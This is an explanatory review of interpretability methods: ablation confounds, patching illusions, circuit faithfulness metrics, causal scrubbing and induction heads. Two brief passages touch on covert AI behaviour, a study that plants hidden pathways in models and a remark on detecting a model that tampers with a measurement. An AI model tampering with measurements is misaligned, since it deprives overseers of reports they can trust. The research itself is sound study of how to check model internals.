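*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* used six models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the top 1% of the weights that matter in all three languages lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60.32%. It also raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. That is far worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would result in a perplexity of about 152,000.

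The study identifies this general degradation as a confound and argues against it by citing a control that removed random weights and the concentration of the losses in the brain's language regions. But the control removed the same number of weights without matching the damage to the model. The intact models also predicted the language regions best, so any collapse would cause the largest losses there.

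The study's language-specific removals are better evidence. In Mistral-8B, removing weights that matter mainly for English harmed predictions most for English listeners, and the French and Chinese removals followed the same pattern. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. These removals had smaller effects and largely preserved the model's overall function.

The aphasia study shows that a loss can look specific on the prompt used to find it but not on others. Its search zeroed attention heads until a classifier judged one answer, a retelling of *Cinderella* or instructions for making a sandwich, to be aphasic. The search reached its target in 54 of 66 cases. But the sets of heads chosen to cause Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. The damage still carried over to other tasks, as the median damaged model got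 4 of 15 comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact.

The study then tried to reverse the damage by projecting out the direction for the targeted kind of aphasia. In 53 of the 54 cases, the classifier no longer found that kind of aphasia, but 52 of those 53 answers were machine gibberish. Removing a random direction had the same effect on the classifier's result in 50 or 51 cases. The search had trimmed each set of heads to the fewest that still met the target, which may be why almost any further disturbance made the answer miss it. A reversal is evidence for an explanation only if it restores normal performance and random reversals do not.

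### Removals that improve a score

Removing a component can also improve performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested three models with about 3 billion weights on arithmetic, coding and two language tasks. For each model and task, they zeroed each attention head in turn, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every set of up to three of those. They chose the best set on one group of examples and tested it on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The gains ranged from 1.3 points to 13.1 points, the largest being SmolLM3's improvement in arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%.

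Evidently, the rest of SmolLM3 could already do the extra sums, so the intact model's lower score understated its ability. Accuracy alone does not show whether the removed heads had interfered with the arithmetic or with something simpler, such as the form of the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues show in a toy model how training can produce such a head. Two tasks share an input U, which is +1 or −1. Task A should ignore U, while task B should add aU to its answer. Suppose a is 2 and the model can only multiply U by one weight, k, for both tasks. The squared error from U is then k² on task A and (2 − k)² on task B. Training minimises the average of the two:

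| | Weight on U | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head that carries U removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The trained model was the best possible compromise between tasks A and B. Removing the head makes its performance on task A perfect but quadruples its error on task B. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ordinary training from small random weights can concentrate the conflicting feature in one head. They do not claim that this happened in the three language models.

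An average over several control tasks can hide off-target effects, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. The average score rose slightly in eight of the 24 SCALPEL removals. Most of those rises could be chance, because each ability was tested with about 50 questions, but a stable average would not prove that every ability was undamaged.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

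Researchers also test a direction by patching it, which means replacing the amount of activation along that direction with the amount from another prompt. If h is the activation on the current prompt, s the activation on the other prompt and v a direction of length 1, then

patched activation = h + (s·v − h·v)v

If the model now answers as it would for the other prompt, v appears to carry the difference between the two. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed even when the model does not use v to carry that difference. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only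 the third carries x to the output.

Suppose x is 1 and the other input is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first or second value alone does not change the output. Patching their combined direction works as well as patching the third value, which the network actually uses, because the first value differs between the inputs and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second. Removal can mislead in the same way. Projecting out the combined direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every x. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network needs this direction, although its output normally depends only on the third value.

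Many such combinations are possible in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that transmits to later heads whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it produces the intended answers. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. Above 100%, the model favours the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the patch.

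| What they patched | Residual stream | MLP in the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0% |

In the residual stream, the "connected" part of a direction is the part that the name mover heads can read, and the direction there passes every check. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

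The same effect may explain why ROME, the fact-editing method, can work in layers where tracing does not find the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions on single directions. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the new answer's probability.

### Whether it is an illusion

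Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of representations, because activations naturally vary in disconnected directions too. They also argue that the test for it rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the connected part of the third value's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the patch's effect disappears.

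This calculation keeps the vector at its reduced length. Stretching it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, gives an output of 5, although they expected stretching to make the loss larger. But the connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5 when stretched. The toy network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, so this version of the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in that network. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 connected directions, and the test did give different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

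Wu and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. But a patch could remove about half of the model's preference without changing its choice, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also fault a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could simply produce the other fact's answer.

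Both groups find that the residual stream carries the name's position and the MLP hardly does. Wu and colleagues also say the original paper advanced the field.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Like Li and Janson, they consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. How much an unusual pathway matters also depends on the claim being tested. It may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control an answer, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches that answer. They add that a patch may look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing each patch in several contexts.

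In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights to test whether researchers could detect them. The models had to choose "he" or "she" for a person such as a king. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had relied on them. When the planted pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through them.

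Measuring the distance between patched and natural activations did not expose the problem, because on this task patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream, in which they held each later neuron within its usual range for the answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways with unusual activity in individual neurons. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

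In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches made with standard methods. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen had barred from the most obvious directions, where the test flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement. These results suggest that hidden pathways are rare in ordinary patching and more common when a search cannot use those directions. But the test caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination was unusual, so it could have missed many natural cases of that kind.

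### Finding the cause

The possible causes of an off-target effect predict different results in follow-up experiments:

| Suspected cause | Follow-up experiment | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Remove smaller parts, or train a selective edit | Whatever harms the target also harms the other ability |
| Overlapping directions | Remove only the part of the direction at right angles to the other ability's direction | The other ability recovers |
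| General damage | Remove something else that lowers overall performance equally | The target ability falls just as much |
| Interference between tasks | Report every task separately, with probabilities as well as accuracy | Some tasks improve while others get worse |
| Abnormal pathway | Patch the whole component, or hold later neurons in their usual range | The effect disappears |

More than one of these can apply at once. Failing to find a selective edit is only weak evidence that the abilities share components, because a better method might find one.

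A removal that harms one ability more than others can still be informative when compared with a control. Suppose removing a set of heads lowers translation scores by 50 points and summarising scores by 20, while a control that does equal overall damage lowers both by 20. If the effects add up, general damage explains the whole loss in summarising but only 20 points of the loss in translation. The remaining 30 points indicate that the heads matter for translation, though they may also matter for abilities that nobody tested. If the control had lowered translation scores by 45 points, only five would remain, and the result would be weak evidence about what the heads do.

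An off-target loss can also suggest a better explanation. In the multilingual study, removing English-specific or French-specific weights harmed predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners. This counts against a strictly separate mechanism for each language, but is consistent with related languages sharing more of their processing. Researchers could test that explanation by predicting, before the next removal, which other languages will show losses and how large those losses will be.

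## Testing a whole circuit against its rivals

Removing one head tests a claim about that head. Researchers often make the broader claim that a listed set of components carries out a whole task, with each component doing a particular job. Such an explanation can be wrong in more ways, because it may omit components that the model uses, include some that it doesn't, or misdescribe what the right components do. Another explanation that contradicts it may also fit the evidence just as well.

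### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have tried many tests of whole explanations on one circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain the IOI task, in which the model should complete a sentence with "Mary" after seeing "Mary" once and "John" twice. The intact model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of such prompts, and the average margin is 3.56 logits.

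Their explanation is that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assign these three steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the name they still attend to. The other groups include the eight backup name movers and two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

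To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved a clue, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. They left every MLP in place. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains what the attention heads contribute but leaves the MLPs' contribution unexplained.

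### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be the average margin between the right name and the wrong one, M the full model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues measured three properties:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every set K of parts of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
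- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's margin substantially.

A toy network shows why faithfulness is not enough. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit consisting of A alone is faithful, because the output still equals X when B is fixed at 0. But it is incomplete, because if A is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit always outputs 0 while the network still works through B. In the circuit containing both components, removing A alone changes nothing, so A looks unnecessary. The minimality test avoids this mistake by first removing a set K, which here is B, and then checking whether removing A makes a difference.

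The IOI circuit had a margin of 3.10 logits, or 87% of the model's. It also did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues also built up sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap between circuit and model. The worst of these sets produced a gap of 3.09 logits, nearly the model's entire margin. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original margin.

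They compared the circuit with a naive rival that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the supporting heads. The rival's margin was within 0.1 of the model's, while their own circuit's was 0.46 away. By faithfulness alone, the rival would be the better explanation. It may come so close partly because its omissions cancel out, as the backups support the right name and the negative heads oppose it.

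In a completeness test, removing the name movers leaves the naive circuit with nothing to output the name, while in the full model the backups take over. Under the hardest completeness test, however, the naive circuit and the larger one did about equally badly. The evidence therefore favours the larger circuit, but also shows that it is missing something.

### Causal scrubbing

All three criteria test which heads belong in the circuit but not what those heads do, because each head in the circuit keeps computing whatever it normally computes. The circuit's faithfulness would be the same even if the duplicate token heads carried a quite different signal from the one attributed to them.

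Redwood Research's 2022 *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test both claims at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The diagram implies that some inputs are interchangeable at each part. For example, if a head only detects whether a name is repeated, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should be interchangeable with its output on another.

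The method then makes every swap that the explanation permits:

1. Choose a reference input.
2. For each part that the explanation names, choose a random input that gives the same value at the matching step of the diagram, and aim to use the part's activation on that input.
3. For parts that the explanation calls unimportant, use activations from any random input.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each named part, and continue back to the start of the network.
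5. Run the network with these activations, repeat for many reference inputs, and measure how well it still performs.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. It says that the third number and a further part, C, don't matter. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, the method might make these choices:

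| Part | What must stay the same | Input chosen |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number in D's input is greater than 3 | (9, 2, 1) |
| B | The second number in D's input is not greater than 3 | (1, 2, 6) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 5, 5) |

In the reference input the second number, 6, passes the check, but B's output now indicates a failure. The explanation allows this because D should depend only on whether at least one check succeeds. A's input is also a mixture, since its second and third numbers can come from another random input. The network still answers correctly if the explanation is right, but its answers should get worse if D actually uses something from C or A also responds to the third number.

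Redwood Research scored the result on a scale from 0%, the loss when the correct labels are shuffled, to 100%, the loss of the intact network. Their first test was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The basic claim was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding a detailed account of how the first two heads work gave 88%. Adding a detailed account of the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The fullest version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

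They also tested an account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, the simple textbook account recovered only 35% of the performance, but the score rose to 86% after they let information flow along several more paths.

These scores are hard to interpret. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it usually scores lower than a vague one, and the claim that everything in the network matters would score 100%. A few months after publication, one author wrote that they no longer knew whether a low score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

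Causal scrubbing also has some more specific limits:

- It swaps only activations whose values match exactly in the diagram, so it handles continuous quantities poorly. It also needs suitable inputs in the dataset.
- It cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, such as profession and sex in the earlier translation example.
- It can overrate an explanation that leaves out parts opposing the right answer. Redwood Research's example is the negative name movers, whose removal makes the remaining heads look more successful.
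- The number of paths to follow can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that changes the score most. This would expose an omission such as the negative name movers, if someone found it.

### How the ablation changes the score

The IOI circuit's 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a measurement, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether the experimenter replaces a component's output everywhere or only on particular connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

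Miller and colleagues then measured the same IOI circuit in different ways. Scores were lower when they resampled activations instead of averaging them, and when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%, where it prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. Replacing individual connections at the specified positions gave a median well above 100%. They find this worrying because the original hypothesis states which heads send information to which others, so this method matches it best.

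Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take a made-up example with two prompts:

| | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average margins gives a score of 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure on the real data too. As in this example, a circuit can match a model on average without matching it on any single prompt. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

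Miller and colleagues argue against treating one ablation method as correct and the others as noisy versions of it. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text, so resampling it changes nothing. Zeroing it, however, breaks the program. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic search methods that used resampling seemed to fail because they missed it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit as well, and made all three methods search over connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

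That connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, in IOI, zero ablation tests for everything needed to produce "Mary", including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that part and tests only how the model selects between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a precise statement of the task the circuit is supposed to perform.

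### Formal tests of six circuits

A circuit's score also needs a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for the ideal properties of a circuit and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers. The other four were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions, and one that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

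The strict tests check whether the circuit is equally likely to do better or worse than the model on a given prompt, whether the network that remains after removing the circuit performs in a way unrelated to the model's performance, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random. For the last check, Shi and colleagues added random paths to each circuit and measured how much removing one added connection changed the result.

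The compiled circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the second and third tests, the Python circuit passed only the third, and the IOI and later-year circuits failed all three. A pass on either of the first two tests is weak evidence. It means only that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real one.

An easier test compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary selections, even though they fall short of the ideal.

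The circuits also contain connections that seem unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that every part of the IOI circuit matters, but their test allowed other parts to be removed first, so the two results are compatible. Some of the removable connections may belong to backup heads that do nothing while the main heads work. Removing those connections would make the circuit smaller but less complete.

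Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less informative. When activations were swapped in from similar prompts, removing the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire model. Zero ablation did not give this odd result. Shi and colleagues conclude that the size of the damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

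Automatic search methods use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, and researchers use it to choose among the resulting circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. As an independent measure, they ran each circuit on new prompts and counted how often it gave the same answer as the model or, for the later-year task, a valid later year. They call it a misranking when the more faithful circuit does worse on this second measure.

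They ran four search methods on four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits found by the same method. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked, with the average loss in percentage points from choosing the wrong circuit in brackets:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
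| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Faithfulness measured with zeros is sometimes little better than choosing at random, which would misrank about half the pairs. It is more reliable under resampling, and most of the errors are small. But when Geng and colleagues made their own variants of published circuits by exchanging some of the connections, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points.

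It is less clear that the circuit with the better faithfulness score is always the worse explanation, because the yardstick counts only the top answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives "Mary" 49%, which changes the answer but hardly changes the probabilities. Another gives "Mary" 90%, which keeps the answer but overstates the model's certainty. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness, but the second scores better on the yardstick. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently in this way.

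The yardstick also relies on resampling, so the high error rates for zero ablation show that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits, as they did in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer. They do not show which circuit the intact model uses.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to changes in the model outside the circuit. They selected 100 pairs that were still misranked on new prompts, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. For 60 of those, restoring roughly 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

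This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, and the check on new prompts makes a lucky fit less likely. But the search tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and many pairs were already close. To show that altered surroundings cause errors in particular, one would also want to know how often the same restorations make a correct ranking wrong.

### Incompatible explanations with perfect scores

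Even a better score could not single out one explanation if several deserved a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. When both inputs are 1, the first method detects both that at least one input is 1 and that both are, while neither condition in the second method holds.

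Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computes XOR by itself and looked for logic gates that matched each circuit's neurons. They found many perfect circuits, and several consistent interpretations for a single circuit. Starting from candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. They tested those neurons by swapping their values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the same network.

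These explanations attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms or different locations, so they are incompatible accounts of what happens inside the network, rather than the same account at different levels of detail. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux and colleagues conclude that explanations are not identifiable under the usual criteria.

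The networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to tell the explanations apart. A language model can be tested with far more inputs and interventions, but it also has vastly more candidate circuits. The naive IOI circuit shows that the problem arises in language models too, since only a test beyond faithfulness gave evidence against it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same two-pathway network as the completeness example to show how a better experiment can help. Suppose the experimenter can also force A or B to be 1:

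| | Normal output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: A alone | X | 1 | X |
| Explanation: B alone | X | X | 1 |
| Explanation: A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the normal output. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify the right one, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and nothing about the network favours one over the other. The two interventions rule out both of these. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, especially if a backup works only in some contexts. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one the method returned.

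### Explanations of random networks

The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found active spots in its brain because it tested many spots without correcting for chance findings. An interpretability method can be checked similarly by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, the same result on a trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

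The proposed test is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, then count how often a random copy scores at least as well. With probes for whether a film review is positive, every layer of the trained BERT model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. With probes for part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

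The random copies do well because the words already contain much of the information, and even random layers pass on some of it for a probe to read. Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for showing that the model has computed something. A third experiment, which shows the contribution of training more clearly, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and from those of copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the word vectors alone scored about 0.45 and the last random layer about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

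The equivalent test for a circuit would run the same search on randomised networks. These networks cannot do IOI, but each has some input-output behaviour that a circuit could reproduce. If small circuits reproduced that behaviour as well as the IOI circuit reproduces GPT-2's, a high faithfulness score would not be evidence of a learned mechanism.

Fully random weights are only one possible comparison. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained model shows what later training added. None of these comparisons rules out rival explanations. For example, in a trained network with two pathways, an explanation that includes only one of them could easily beat every random copy.

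### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu's position paper of May 2026 calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For the IOI circuit, the list would include at least the following:

- The explanation covers attention heads and takes the MLPs as given.
- The averages from sentences with three different names remove the information that matters and little else.
- The average margin over prompts from 15 sentence templates is a fair measure of the behaviour.
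- No untested combination of heads would reveal an important omission.

Wang and colleagues state the first of these assumptions and report evidence against the last. Miller and colleagues' results cast doubt on the third. Disclosing the assumptions would show readers which experiment could overturn the conclusion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for similar information about every explanation: what it is meant to predict, which alternatives were allowed, how large its errors are, how much it varies between datasets and random seeds, and which rival explanations have not been ruled out. It argues that this need not take much computation, since several comparisons require no retraining and little more than one extra run of the network. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

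### The actual algorithm or a useful one

How much validation is enough depends partly on what an explanation is for. Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. They can draw on Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A rival with an equally good score is a serious problem for a realist, because at most one of two incompatible accounts can be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that can single it out.

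Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict or control the model, so they may accept two incompatible circuits that work equally well for that purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider this a legitimate response to the conflict, though they note that people usually expect a single explanation and feel they have not understood something without one.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI circuit and causal scrubbing, took a more pragmatic view after seeing the results. In a later review of causal scrubbing, he called its results on IOI "mediocre" and wrote that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. He expects no one will, and thinks researchers who use a model's internals should measure success on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. His team gave up interpretability research a few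 months after publishing causal scrubbing.

Others drew a less drastic conclusion. One researcher worried in the comments that causal scrubbing is too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit. Another reported that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This result is consistent with Shlegeris's view of larger models, but it shows that an explanation can pass a demanding test.

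Low scores on IOI are evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but they don't show that a complete one is impossible. The pragmatic approach still needs controls, because a method can seem useful even when a random or much simpler one would have done as well.

The IOI circuit has had one test of this kind. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The result supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but it is little evidence about which heads detect it. Wang and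 colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. A fairer test of the circuit's usefulness would compare how many such failures people find with and without it.

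## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

A language model shown a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word too, although its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic proposed that most of it comes from one kind of attention head, the induction head, but they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) described this as the prevailing view and set out to test it.

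### How the head completes A B … A with B

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". Two heads in different layers work together:

1. At the word "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head's query matches positions that follow an earlier "Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
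3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The same rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after they developed induction heads.

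They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must raise that token's logit. They hypothesised, much more broadly, that the same heads or similar ones also match tokens that are merely alike, and that this looser matching produces most in-context learning in large models. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine exact and partial matches. The proof does not establish how much trained models rely on such a circuit.

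### Strong evidence in small models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, this improvement appeared suddenly, early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence.

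They then changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head now used a mixture of two keys:

key used at position j = s × key at position j + (1 − s) × key at position j − 1

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This gives every position information about the token before it, which is normally the earlier head's job. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. The experiment was a real risk for the hypothesis, though the change might also have helped other mechanisms that depend on the previous token.

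The ablations covered only models with one to six layers. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive about the main mechanism, since MLPs and heads can interact and one head can mask the loss of another. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights. They graded their best evidence for each claim as follows:

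| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models was mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, along with a few striking examples. The timing could be checked at only about 15 points in training. One head in the 13-billion-weight model met the definition of an induction head and also attended to the matching word in another language during translation. Another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current one.

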